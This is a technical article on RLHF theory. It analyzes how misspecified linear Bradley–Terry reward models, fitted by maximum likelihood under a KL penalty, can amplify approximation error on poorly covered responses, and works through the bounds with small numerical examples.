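# Misspecified linear rewards in KL-regularized RLHF: how the suboptimality bounds change

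## Linear preference rewards, the KL penalty, and how the model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, so developers also limit how far this training can go.

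Theoretical work on RLHF usually makes two assumptions about the reward. The first is that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference in reward into a probability of choosing each answer. The second is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If both hold, more comparisons bring the fitted reward closer to the true one, and theorems bound how good the resulting language model will be. If either fails, the preference model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of weights reproduces the process that generated the data. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, point out that the best predictor in a misspecified class can remain biased even with unlimited, noiseless data. How much this bias weakens the guarantee depends partly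 on the usual KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving away from the original model, and partly on which answers people compared.

### Comparisons, features and the likelihood

A prompt x comes from some fixed distribution, and the language model answers with a response y. A policy π is the rule by which it answers: π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The theory mostly treats a whole response as a single choice. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, with one prompt, one response, one reward and no later consequences. The true reward r*(x, y) defines how good the response is. Nobody observes it. Annotators see a prompt with two responses, y and y′, and pick one, and under the Bradley–Terry model they pick y with probability

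P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win with probability 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 0.73 probability of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. The log-odds that y beats y′ equal the reward of y minus the reward of y′, so log-odds add along a chain. If y beats y′ with log-odds 1, and y′ beats y″ with log-odds 2, then y beats y″ with log-odds 3. This holds for any reward function, linear or not, so we can use it to test whether a table of preferences could have come from one.

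*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies both learning from comparisons and learning from directly observed rewards. The policy's objective is the same in both settings, and only the way of estimating r* differs.

The linear assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r_θ(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where the feature map φ(x, y) turns each prompt and response into d numbers. Reward models used in practice often have a similar form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common construction as a fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top that outputs a single score. The features are the values the network computes just below that layer. The linear assumption is an idealization because it holds these features fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise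 or K-wise Comparisons*, fix them for simplicity, and note that in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, reward learning could adjust the features too.

Maximum likelihood picks the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. For comparison i, let Δ_i be the features of the winning response minus those of the losing one. The fitted weights θ̂ minimize

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ_i log σ(θᵀΔ_i).

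This is logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. The fitted reward is r̂(x, y) = θ̂ᵀφ(x, y).

### The KL penalty and the Gibbs policy

Suppose a developer simply maximized r̂. The best policy would then always give the single highest-scoring response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such a policy loses the diversity and fidelity that a generative model needs; their example is a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to avoid answering at all. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for its distance from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training:

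J_r(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

In the first expectation, y is drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref makes unlikely. The KL weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The notation is easy to mistake because Hong and colleagues write η for 1/β, while Xiong and colleagues write η for β.

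The maximizer has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum over responses that makes the probabilities add to one. To prove that π_r maximizes the objective, we solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z, and substitute this into the objective at a single prompt. The result is β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_r.

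A smaller β moves the Gibbs policy further toward high-reward responses. Suppose a prompt has two responses, a poor one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The Gibbs policy raises the good response's probability to 0.23 at β = 1 and to 0.86 at β = 0.25. If the reference policy gives a response probability zero, the Gibbs policy does too at every positive β, because the formula multiplies by π_ref. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) accordingly describes KL-regularized alignment as a reweighting of responses that the base model already supports.

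The derivation does not require the reward to be linear. Hong and colleagues emphasize this because it determines the benchmark under misspecification. The learner's policy is still compared with the Gibbs policy of r*, even when r* lies outside the class of rewards the learner can represent.

### Two gaps

There are two natural ways to say how far a policy falls short, and the literature uses both. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, define them side by side. The true-reward gap G(π) is the highest expected true reward any policy can reach, minus the expected true reward of π. The regularized gap R(π) makes the same comparison after subtracting β times the KL divergence from each side, so its benchmark is the Gibbs policy π_r*. By the identity above, the regularized gap has a simple form:

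R(π) = β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_r*(·|x))].

The true-reward gap and the regularized gap can rank policies in opposite orders. In the two-response case at β = 1, the Gibbs policy of the true reward has a regularized gap of zero by definition, but its true-reward gap is 0.77 because it still gives the poor response 77% of the time. A policy that always gives the good response has a true-reward gap of zero and a regularized gap of 1.46. Applying a theorem about one gap to the other therefore requires a bound on their difference, D(π) = G(π) − R(π).

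Let π_opt be a policy with the highest expected true reward, and write K(π) for the average KL divergence of π from π_ref. Nika and colleagues give bounds that, for the exact Gibbs policy, read

β·K(π_r*) − β·K(π) ≤ D(π) ≤ β·K(π_opt) − β·K(π).

The left inequality holds because π_opt earns at least as much true reward as π_r*, and the right one holds because π_r* does at least as well as π_opt on the regularized objective. The true-reward gap is therefore at most the regularized gap plus β·K(π_opt). Nika and colleagues remark that this last quantity stays moderate if the optimal policy is not far from the reference policy, but that condition is hard to meet for long texts. If the best answer to a prompt is one particular text of 200 tokens, each of which the reference policy would produce with probability one half, K(π_opt) is about 139. Even β = 0.05 then makes the extra term about 7, so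 the bound still holds but is uninformative, because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

### What holds when the model is right

Assume now that r* really is linear, with weights θ*, and that people really do choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the realizable case. Scale the features to length at most 1 and let the weights have length at most B. The comparisons enter through the matrix Σ = (1/n) · Σ_i Δ_i Δ_iᵀ, which records how much the compared responses differed in each feature direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

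‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

The norm on the left is the square root of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*), C is a constant, and λ is a small number that keeps Σ + λI invertible. So θ* lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂ whose size shrinks like √(d/n). The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the compared responses differed more often.

The bound comes from dividing the size of the gradient noise by the curvature of the loss. At the true weights θ*, the gradient is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so its size is of order √(d/n). The curvature is at least γΣ, where γ is the slope of σ at the largest possible reward difference. The errors have mean zero only because the choice probabilities equal σ(θᵀΔ) at θ = θ*. Under misspecification this equality fails, so the argument no longer holds and the estimator converges to a different target.

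Nika and colleagues use the constant γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2B) + e^(2B)), since two rewards between −B and B can differ by 2B. (The lemma of Zhu and colleagues has B in those exponents, though their later theorem on rankings split into pairs has 2B.) The factor 1/γ grows with the reward difference because near-certain choices contain little information about how much better the winner was. It is about 5 if differences stay below 1 and about 150 if they reach 5.

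From weights to policies takes a few more steps, which Nika and colleagues carry out for the policy π̂ that maximizes the regularized objective under r̂. Write its regularized gap as a sum of three differences:

1. the value of π_r* under r* minus its value under r̂;
2. the value of π_r* under r̂ minus the value of π̂ under r̂;
3. the value of π̂ under r̂ minus its value under r*.

The middle difference is at most zero, since π̂ is the best policy for r̂ (sampling a finite set of prompts adds a small term of order 1/√n). In the outer two the KL terms cancel. What remains is the error r* − r̂ averaged under π_r*, minus the same error averaged under π̂. For linear rewards this equals (θ* − θ̂)ᵀv, where v is the difference between the average features of the two policies, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits it into the size of the ellipsoid and the length of v measured in the inverse of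 Σ + λI. Replacing the second factor by its worst case gives their theorem:

G(π̂) = Θ(Λ · √((d + log(6/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)) + D(π̂), with Λ = ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)‖.

Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the feature directions. It is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ + λI, so one poorly compared direction is enough to make it large. If some direction never appears in the comparisons, Λ equals 1/√λ, and its product with √(λB²) is at least B however large n becomes. So even in the realizable case, more data corrects only errors in directions that the comparisons cover. Xiong and colleagues consider uniform coverage of prompts and responses extremely hard to achieve in practice, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

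Zhu and colleagues show that the difficulty is not an artefact of the proof by constructing a linear problem with four responses. On this problem, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward without a KL penalty has an expected true-reward gap of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. A pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the ellipsoid, has a gap of order 1/√n on the same problem. Pessimism needs good coverage only of the optimal policy's features, whereas Λ requires good coverage in every direction.

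The lower bound in the theorem's Θ comes from a worst-case result of Zhu and colleagues about expected true reward, so it does not show that 1/√n is the best possible rate for the regularized gap. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gives a two-stage sampling scheme that, when the reference policy has good coverage, reaches a small regularized gap g using on the order of 1/(βg) samples, multiplied by a term for the size of the reward class. At a fixed β, the gap then shrinks like 1/n.

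### Four ways to be wrong

The simplest failure is a true reward that is not linear in the features. Suppose the only feature is length, in hundreds of words, and people prefer medium-length answers, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 at lengths 1, 2 and 3. A linear reward cannot peak in the middle. The Bradley–Terry formula still holds with the true reward r*, and adding a second feature, such as length squared, would fix the model.

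Adding features does not help when the link is wrong, meaning that choices depend on the reward difference through some function other than σ. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula but click at random in one comparison out of ten, and three responses have rewards 0, 3 and 6. The log-odds are then 2.28 between neighbouring responses and 2.90 between the first and the last. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add, so the last figure would have to be 4.56. No reward function can therefore fit all three comparisons under that model, even though the annotators' choices depend on a true reward.

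Annotators may also differ from one another. Suppose half of them pick the brief answer nine times in ten, and the other half pick the detailed one nine times in ten. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled data split evenly, as they would if no one had a preference, so the fitted reward difference is zero. With three or more responses, the pooled log-odds will generally violate the chain rule as well.

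Preferences can also be cyclic. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, trace such cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes a table of preferences, constructed as a counterexample and not collected from people, in which response b beats d with probability 0.98, d beats c with 0.944, and c beats b with 0.644. The three log-odds sum to 7.3, whereas under any reward they would sum to zero because the reward differences around the cycle cancel.

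These failures differ in whether there is still a clear true reward to optimize. If the reward is nonlinear or the link function is wrong, r* still exists and both gaps are still well defined. If annotators have different rewards, someone has to decide whose reward counts or how to average them. If the preferences contain a cycle, there may be no true reward.

### Measuring the error

Before measuring the distance between a linear reward and the true one, it helps to discard any difference that depends only on the prompt, because it has no effect. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, because the 5 cancels in the difference. It also leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged, because exp(5/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ by a function of the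 prompt alone, and show that equivalent rewards yield the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The shift can vary between prompts but must be the same for all responses to a prompt, so a bonus only for responses with bullet points is a real error.

Overlooking this makes bounds look worse than they are. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight, and the inverse of Σ + λI grows without bound in that direction as λ goes to zero, even though the weight doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting a fixed reference vector, such as (1, 0), from all the features removes the problem. The coefficient Λ would still include that direction, because it takes the worst direction overall.

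The strongest measure of misspecification is the largest pointwise error. Allowing for the harmless shift c(x), define

ε = min over θ and c of max over x and y of |r*(x, y) − θᵀφ(x, y) − c(x)|.

Nika and colleagues assume a bound of this type, and Hong and colleagues use its square. Neither definition includes the shift, so both can overstate the error. In the length example, the closest linear reward is off by 0.6 without a shift and by 0.5 with one. A small ε is useful because the bound holds for every policy at once. But it is a strong assumption for language models, because a single gibberish string with a badly wrong score makes ε large, even if no policy would ever produce that string.

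Averages are more forgiving. Write e(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r_θ(x, y) for the error of a particular linear reward. Its average squared error under the learned policy is

E[(e(x, y) − e(x, y′))²], with y from π̂ and y′ from π_ref.

Taking a difference cancels the shift. The second response has to come from the reference policy because, if both came from π̂, a policy that had collapsed onto one terrible response would show no error. Li and Yang (2024) take a similar approach, limiting the error only on the states and actions that relevant policies reach, and Hong and colleagues contrast this with their own pointwise condition. The drawback of measuring error under π̂ is that π̂ depends on the fitted reward, so nobody can check the condition before training.

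The weakest measure takes the same average with both responses drawn from the comparison distribution, which produced the annotators' pairs. It is the easiest to control because the data come from that distribution. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), for instance, builds its confidence set from the sum of squared errors in reward differences over the pairs already compared. But a small value gives little assurance about the error on responses that annotators rarely saw.

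The length example shows how much the two averages can differ. The linear reward with slope 1 is exactly right about the step from 100 to 200 words and wrong by 2 about the step from 200 to 300. Suppose 98% of comparisons are between the two shorter lengths, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%. The average squared error under the comparison distribution is then 0.08. If the reference policy chooses the three lengths equally often and β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy for this linear reward gives the longest answer 87% of the time. The average squared error under that policy is 2.49, about 31 times as large. In general, if no pair of distinct responses is more than M times as likely under the policy's sampling as under the comparison distribution, the average under the policy is at most M times the average under the comparison distribution. In this example, M is about 33.

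All three measures require a true reward. Cyclic preferences have none, so the natural substitute is the loss itself. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that any single reward in the class can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses reachable on each pair separately. For the logistic loss, this gap is zero when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward. In a cycle, a reward can match any one of the pairs but not all of them at once, so the gap is positive.

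## What maximum likelihood fits when no linear reward is right

Logistic regression returns an estimate even when its model is wrong. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood estimators in general still converge to a well-defined limit in this case, though the limit may not match the parameters the analyst cares about. For preference data, we can work out this limit and how far it can be from the best linear reward.

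### The limiting fit

Suppose the comparison distribution supplies a prompt and two responses, y and y′. Write z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) for the difference in features, and p for the true probability that an annotator picks y. As the number of comparisons grows, the average loss ℓ(θ) approaches its expectation,

L(θ) = −E[p · log σ(θᵀz) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(θᵀz))].

Because choices are random, even predicting p exactly would leave some loss. Subtracting this unavoidable loss from L(θ) gives the average KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with probability p and the other with probability σ(θᵀz). The limiting fit θ_∞ minimizes this average, so it is the linear reward whose predicted choices are hardest to distinguish from the real ones on the pairs annotators see. Responses outside those pairs don't affect L.

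The loss L is convex. If every p lies strictly between 0 and 1, which holds whenever the true reward is bounded, L grows without bound in every direction that the comparisons cover, so a finite minimizer exists. The minimizer is unique if Σ = E[zzᵀ], the earlier matrix Σ with the average over the data replaced by an expectation, is invertible. This argument doesn't require a true reward to exist, so maximum likelihood also has a limiting fit when preferences are cyclic.

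Setting the gradient of L to zero gives

E[(p − σ(θ_∞ᵀz)) · z] = 0.

In the realizable case, the term in brackets is zero for every pair. Under misspecification it is not, and the fit only makes the errors, weighted by z, average to zero. The fit therefore depends on how often each pair is compared. In the earlier length example, where the true reward peaks in the middle, the limiting fit has slope 0 if annotators compare the three pairs equally often. With the earlier mix, in which 98% of comparisons are between the two shorter lengths, the slope is 0.94. The closest linear reward, allowing a constant shift, has slope 0, so the fit matches it in the first case but not the second.

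This dependence is easy to overlook because it disappears when the model is correct. The Bradley–Terry model specifies the probability of each choice given the pair, but not how the pairs are generated. In *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Vuong extends White's theory to such conditional models and emphasizes that inference is robust to a wrong model of the conditioning variables, which here are the pairs. In the realizable case, a developer can therefore compare any pairs that cover all the feature directions and still recover θ*. Under misspecification, each comparison distribution has its own limiting fit, so two laboratories with the same annotators and features but different pairs would converge to different rewards.

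### Sampling error around the limit

With finite data, θ̂ scatters around θ_∞. For large n its covariance is approximately J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹. The matrix J = E[σ′(θ_∞ᵀz) · zzᵀ] is the curvature of the loss, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The matrix V = E[(b − σ(θ_∞ᵀz))² · zzᵀ] is the variance of the gradient, where b is 1 if the annotator picks y and 0 otherwise. If the model is right, V equals J and the covariance reduces to the textbook J⁻¹/n. In general, a little algebra gives

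V − J = E[(p − σ)(1 − 2σ) · zzᵀ], with σ short for σ(θ_∞ᵀz).

A pair's contribution is positive when the fitted reward exaggerates a preference. If the fit predicts that y wins with probability 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, the squared error averages 0.25, whereas it would average 0.09 if the fit were correct. Ordinary standard errors are then too small. White therefore warns that the standard Wald, likelihood-ratio and Lagrange multiplier tests are invalid under misspecification, and gives versions that allow for it.

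The sandwich formula corrects only the width of a confidence region. The region is still centred on θ_∞ and shrinks to it as n grows, no matter how bad the reward given by θ_∞ is.

### Four responses

A small instance shows how bad it can be. There is one prompt with four responses, two features, and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
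| A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.9 |

A weight of 0.9 on the second feature gets D right, but no weight on the first feature fits both B and C, because B requires a weight of 1 and C requires 0. If the linear reward has no constant, the best compromise is a first weight of 1/11, which underrates B and overrates C by 0.091. This error is the approximation error ε as Nika and colleagues define it. Allowing the harmless shift c(x) reduces ε to 0.05, with a weight of 0 on the first feature and 0.05 added to every response. By either measure, the rewards are nearly linear.

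Suppose annotators compare only A with B and A with D, equally often. The A–B pairs involve only the first feature. B beats A with probability σ(0.1) = 0.525, which the fit matches exactly when the first weight is 1. So the limiting fit is (1, 0.9). It rates C at 1, above D, although C is worth 0 and D is the best response. The error on C is 11 times the approximation error without a shift and 20 times the approximation error with one. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always outputs C.

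Moving the first weight from 1 to 0 raises the expected loss by only about 0.0006 per comparison, but with enough comparisons that difference determines the estimate. After 80,000 comparisons, the standard error of the first weight is about 0.1, so the estimate is ten standard errors from the value that would be right for C. A specification test would not expose the problem with any amount of data on these pairs, because the rewards are linear on A, B and D, so the fitted model gives every recorded choice the correct probability.

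Now add A–C pairs, in equal number to the other two. The first weight has to balance the two sources of evidence:

0.1 · (σ(0.1) − σ(0.1w)) + (σ(0) − σ(w)) = 0.

The solution is w ≈ 0.01. C's fitted reward drops from 1 to 0.01, and the remaining error is in B's fitted reward, which is now 0.001 instead of 0.1. This limiting fit is a good one, but it agrees with neither version of the closest linear reward (first weight 0.091 without a shift, 0 with one). C differs from A by ten times as much as B does, so each A–C pair has about a hundred times the weight of an A–B pair in the first feature. One A–C pair for every hundred A–B pairs would halve C's fitted reward, and one for every 850 or so would put C below D. A–C pairs also make the misspecification visible, since B beats A 52.5% of the time and the model predicts 50.02%. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 1,600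 A–B comparisons.

### From approximation error to reward error

The general bound compares the limiting fit with the closest linear reward. Let θ_ε be the weights that attain the approximation error ε, so that, after the shift, r* differs from θ_εᵀφ by at most ε at every response. Assume choices follow the Bradley–Terry model under r*, and write s for the true reward difference within a pair.

The shift cancels in a difference, and each of the two responses contributes an error of at most ε, so |s − θ_εᵀz| ≤ 2ε. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. The choice probabilities under the closest linear reward are therefore off by at most

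|p − σ(θ_εᵀz)| ≤ 2ε/4 = ε/2.

Next consider the expected score at θ_ε, g = E[(p − σ(θ_εᵀz)) · z], which is minus the gradient of L. It would be zero if θ_ε were the limiting fit. For any vector u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

uᵀg = E[(p − σ(θ_εᵀz)) · uᵀz] ≤ (ε/2) · √(E[(uᵀz)²]) = (ε/2) · ‖u‖_Σ.

The norm ‖g‖_(Σ⁻¹) is by definition the largest value of uᵀg over all u with ‖u‖_Σ = 1, so it is at most ε/2. This bound has no factor of d because the compared pairs limit how much an error in the probabilities can change the weights.

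The last step turns the score into a distance. Let κ be the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences between θ_εᵀz and θ_∞ᵀz on compared pairs. Since the gradient of L vanishes at θ_∞,

κ · ‖θ_∞ − θ_ε‖²_Σ ≤ E[(σ(θ_∞ᵀz) − σ(θ_εᵀz)) · (θ_∞ − θ_ε)ᵀz] = gᵀ(θ_∞ − θ_ε) ≤ (ε/2) · ‖θ_∞ − θ_ε‖_Σ.

Dividing by the distance gives ‖θ_∞ − θ_ε‖_Σ ≤ ε/(2κ). For any pair with feature difference z, compared or not, the limiting fit then satisfies

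|θ_∞ᵀz − s| ≤ 2ε + (ε/(2κ)) · ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹).

The first term is the error of the closest linear reward. The second is the extra error from fitting to these particular comparisons, and its factor ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹)/(2κ) is the misspecification amplification. As in the realizable case, the norm is large when z points in a direction in which the compared responses hardly differed.

The constant κ depends on θ_∞, which is not known in advance. Restricting the weights to length at most B, as Zhu and colleagues and Nika and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The derivation still holds if θ_ε satisfies the restriction. The gradient at θ_∞ may no longer be zero, but moving from θ_∞ toward θ_ε cannot lower the loss, which is enough for the inequality. With features of length at most 1, κ is then at least the constant γ from the realizable bound. The factor 1/(2κ) is therefore at most half the earlier 1/γ, or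 about 75 if reward differences reach 5.

That figure is usually too pessimistic. The derivation uses the steepest slope of σ to bound the score and the shallowest to bound the curvature, although a given pair of responses has nearly the same slope in both places. When the errors are small, p − σ(θᵀz) is approximately σ′(s) · (s − θᵀz), and maximum likelihood behaves like a least-squares fit to the true reward differences, with each pair weighted by σ′(s). Pairs with near-certain outcomes get little weight, but their small slopes do not inflate the error on the other pairs.

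We can check the inequality on the four-response instance. The table uses ε = 0.05, the closest linear reward (0, 0.9) and κ = 0.206, the slope of σ at 0.9. In the last row, annotators compare A, C and D but never see B.

| Pairs compared, equally often | Limiting fit | ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹) for A–C | Actual error on A–C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–D | (1, 0.9) | 14.1 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| A–B, A–D, A–C | (0.01, 0.9) | 1.72 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
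| A–C, A–D, C–D | (0, 0.9) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.27 |

In the first row the bound is less than twice the actual error, so the amplification is not only the result of a loose proof. With ε = 0.091, from the version without a shift, the same bound would be 3.31. In the other two rows the bound on A–C is loose, mostly because of the 2ε term. That term is needed for A–B, where the second comparison distribution gives an error of 0.099 and the bound is 0.12.

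The derivation also covers a wrong link function. If p differs from σ(s) by at most τ, the score bound becomes ε/2 + τ, and the amplified term becomes (ε/2 + τ)/κ times ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹). If annotators click at random in one comparison out of ten, τ is at most 0.05, which adds as much to this term as increasing ε by 0.1.

With finite data we also have to add the sampling error, which is multiplied by the same norm. Measured in the Σ⁻¹ norm, the random part of the score is typically at most about ½ · √(d/n), and the systematic part is at most ε/2. The two bounds are equal when n is about d/ε². Beyond that point, extra comparisons of the same kind mostly make the estimate of a wrong reward more precise. That point comes after about 800 comparisons in the instance, and after about 410,000 with 4,096 features and ε = 0.1.

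Collecting a different kind of comparison can still help because it changes Σ, and therefore the limiting fit. Some regression methods for misspecified models also avoid part of the amplification without new data.

### Where the √d comes from

Choosing the comparisons well can reduce the amplification, but only down to a limit. Averaged over the comparison distribution, ‖z‖² in the Σ⁻¹ norm equals the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d, so under any distribution the norm is at least √d on some compared pair. A classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz on experimental design shows that some distribution keeps the norm at most √d for every available pair. In the four-response instance, that distribution is in the last row of the table, where the largest norm is √2. With the best possible comparisons, the bound on any reward difference becomes 2ε + ε√d/(2κ).

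Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, applied the same theorem to a learner who observes rewards directly and without noise. The learner queries at most 4d · log log d + 16 actions (here, responses) chosen by a near-optimal design, fits a linear reward by least squares, and picks the action that maximizes it. They prove that if the true rewards are within ε of linear, the fitted reward is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth for every action, so the chosen action falls short of the best by at most twice that. Their proof is close to the one above, but κ does not appear because least squares does not involve σ. For noisy feedback from a simulator, *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) summarizes the known result as a shortfall of order ε√d with a number of samples polynomial in d/ε.

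A cleverer method cannot remove the √d in general. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, found the underlying obstacle in sequential problems, and Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to bandits. Imagine k responses of which one is worth δ and the rest are worth nothing. Give them feature vectors of length 1 that are nearly orthogonal, with inner products of at most ε/δ. If we set the weights to δ times the features of the good response, the linear reward is exactly right on that response and off by at most ε on the others. But this works whichever response is the good one. The features therefore give no hint where to look, and the learner has to try about half of the responses. In d dimensions there is room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors, so for some feature maps a learner who wants a shortfall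 below δ needs at least

½ · exp(((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)²)

queries in expectation. Once δ reaches ε√d the exponent is below 1/8 and the bound is empty, which is the point where the positive result takes over, up to constants.

When d = 4,096, a learner could need 10⁵⁵ queries to guarantee a shortfall below 2ε, but needs about 35,000 if it accepts a shortfall of up to 183ε. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the 183ε guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.005.

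Preference data cannot make the problem easier than exact rewards would. A learner that can query exact rewards can simulate a Bradley–Terry comparison with two queries, so a method that needed few comparisons would also need few queries. The lower bound assumes that the learner wants the single best response and has no reference policy to start from, which is not quite the situation in RLHF.

How typical the hard case is is a matter of judgement. Du and colleagues argue that it isn't pathological, since random unit vectors are nearly orthogonal and almost any feature map produces a hard instance. This is true of the features, but the construction also needs an extreme reward, where one response is good and all the others have the same reward. Lattimore and colleagues describe their result as having a worst-case flavour, and they also give a measure tailored to the feature map. It is the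 largest factor by which a linear function's maximum magnitude over all actions can exceed its maximum magnitude on the q queried actions, when those q are chosen to make the factor as small as possible. This factor determines the achievable estimation error up to a constant, and it can be far below √d.

The upper bound is the harder one to use for language models. Computing a near-optimal design requires examining the features of every action, which Lattimore and colleagues list as an open problem. Nobody can do this for all possible texts. Developers mostly compare responses that some model produced, and this sampling doesn't guarantee that ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹) stays near √d on responses that the model rarely writes.

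None of this affects average accuracy on the comparison distribution. Lattimore and colleagues note that in ordinary supervised learning, where test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the ε² term. Likewise, by the distance bound above, the limiting fit's root-mean-square error in reward differences over compared pairs is at most 2ε + ε/(2κ). Held-out accuracy on such pairs would therefore not reveal the error on response C. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that the distribution on which the learner must be accurate is not known in advance.

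### A bound without constants

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound on reward learning, for general parametric rewards, in which every non-zero term depends on the sample size. This seems at first to contradict the discussion above, since such a bound should be impossible if approximation error leaves a constant term.

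Chen and colleagues bound the distance between θ̂ and the true weights θ*. They assume that these weights exist and lie in the set the learner searches, so ε is zero. The constants they remove come from the earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues, not from ε.

For linear rewards the constant in question is the λB² in the realizable bound. Chen and colleagues replace it by a factor. Their bound is of order

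((λ + α)/(ζα)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where α is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and ζ is a lower bound on the slope of σ, like κ and γ. It goes to zero as n grows if α is positive. This is tidier than the earlier result but not a large change, because Zhu and colleagues prove their bound for every λ > 0, and an analyst can let λ shrink like 1/n and make the constant vanish too.

Chen and colleagues improve on the bound of Zhu and colleagues in the nonlinear case. The earlier bound contains a term for the curvature of the reward in its parameters, which remains even at λ = 0. This term comes from averaging, over comparisons, the prediction error times a matrix of second derivatives. Zhu and colleagues bound that average by its worst case. Chen and colleagues observe that the prediction errors have mean zero at θ*, so the average there shrinks as data accumulate, and they bound how much it changes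 between θ* and θ̂. Their result requires a large enough sample and a bound B on the parameters that is small relative to the curvature.

Both parts of the argument require prediction errors to have mean zero for each pair, and this fails under misspecification. At the closest reward θ_ε, the expected error on a pair is p − σ(θ_εᵀz), which can have magnitude ε/2. At the limiting fit, the errors cancel when weighted by the features, but not necessarily when weighted by second derivatives. In a nonlinear model, the constant that Chen and colleagues eliminate would return, in addition to the approximation error.

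The four-response instance illustrates the difference. With A–B and A–D comparisons, α is 0.005, so the coverage condition holds. The data on those pairs are distributed exactly as they would be if θ* were (1, 0.9), and θ̂ converges to that value at the rate the theorem gives. The theorem gives no guarantee for C because it assumes that θ* reproduces the reward of every response, which is false here. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and end by listing as an open question whether any meaningful bound holds when the optimal parameters lie outside the search space. For linear rewards, the amplification inequality above is such a bound, but it contains the constant that theirs avoids.

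Their advice on collecting data carries over better than their theorem. They propose choosing new comparisons to raise α, which also limits the amplification because ‖z‖_(Σ⁻¹) is at most ‖z‖/√α. They tested this on a simulated running robot, with a reward network of 84 parameters trained on 100 preferences. The network agreed with 73.4% of the preferences in a set of 10,000. Agreement rose to 77.4% after adding 50 random samples, or to 96.4% after adding 50 selected by their method instead. The difference is large, but it comes from one small task, and the experiment does not separate the effect of lower sampling error from that of lower amplification.

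## How a reward error reaches the policy through the KL penalty

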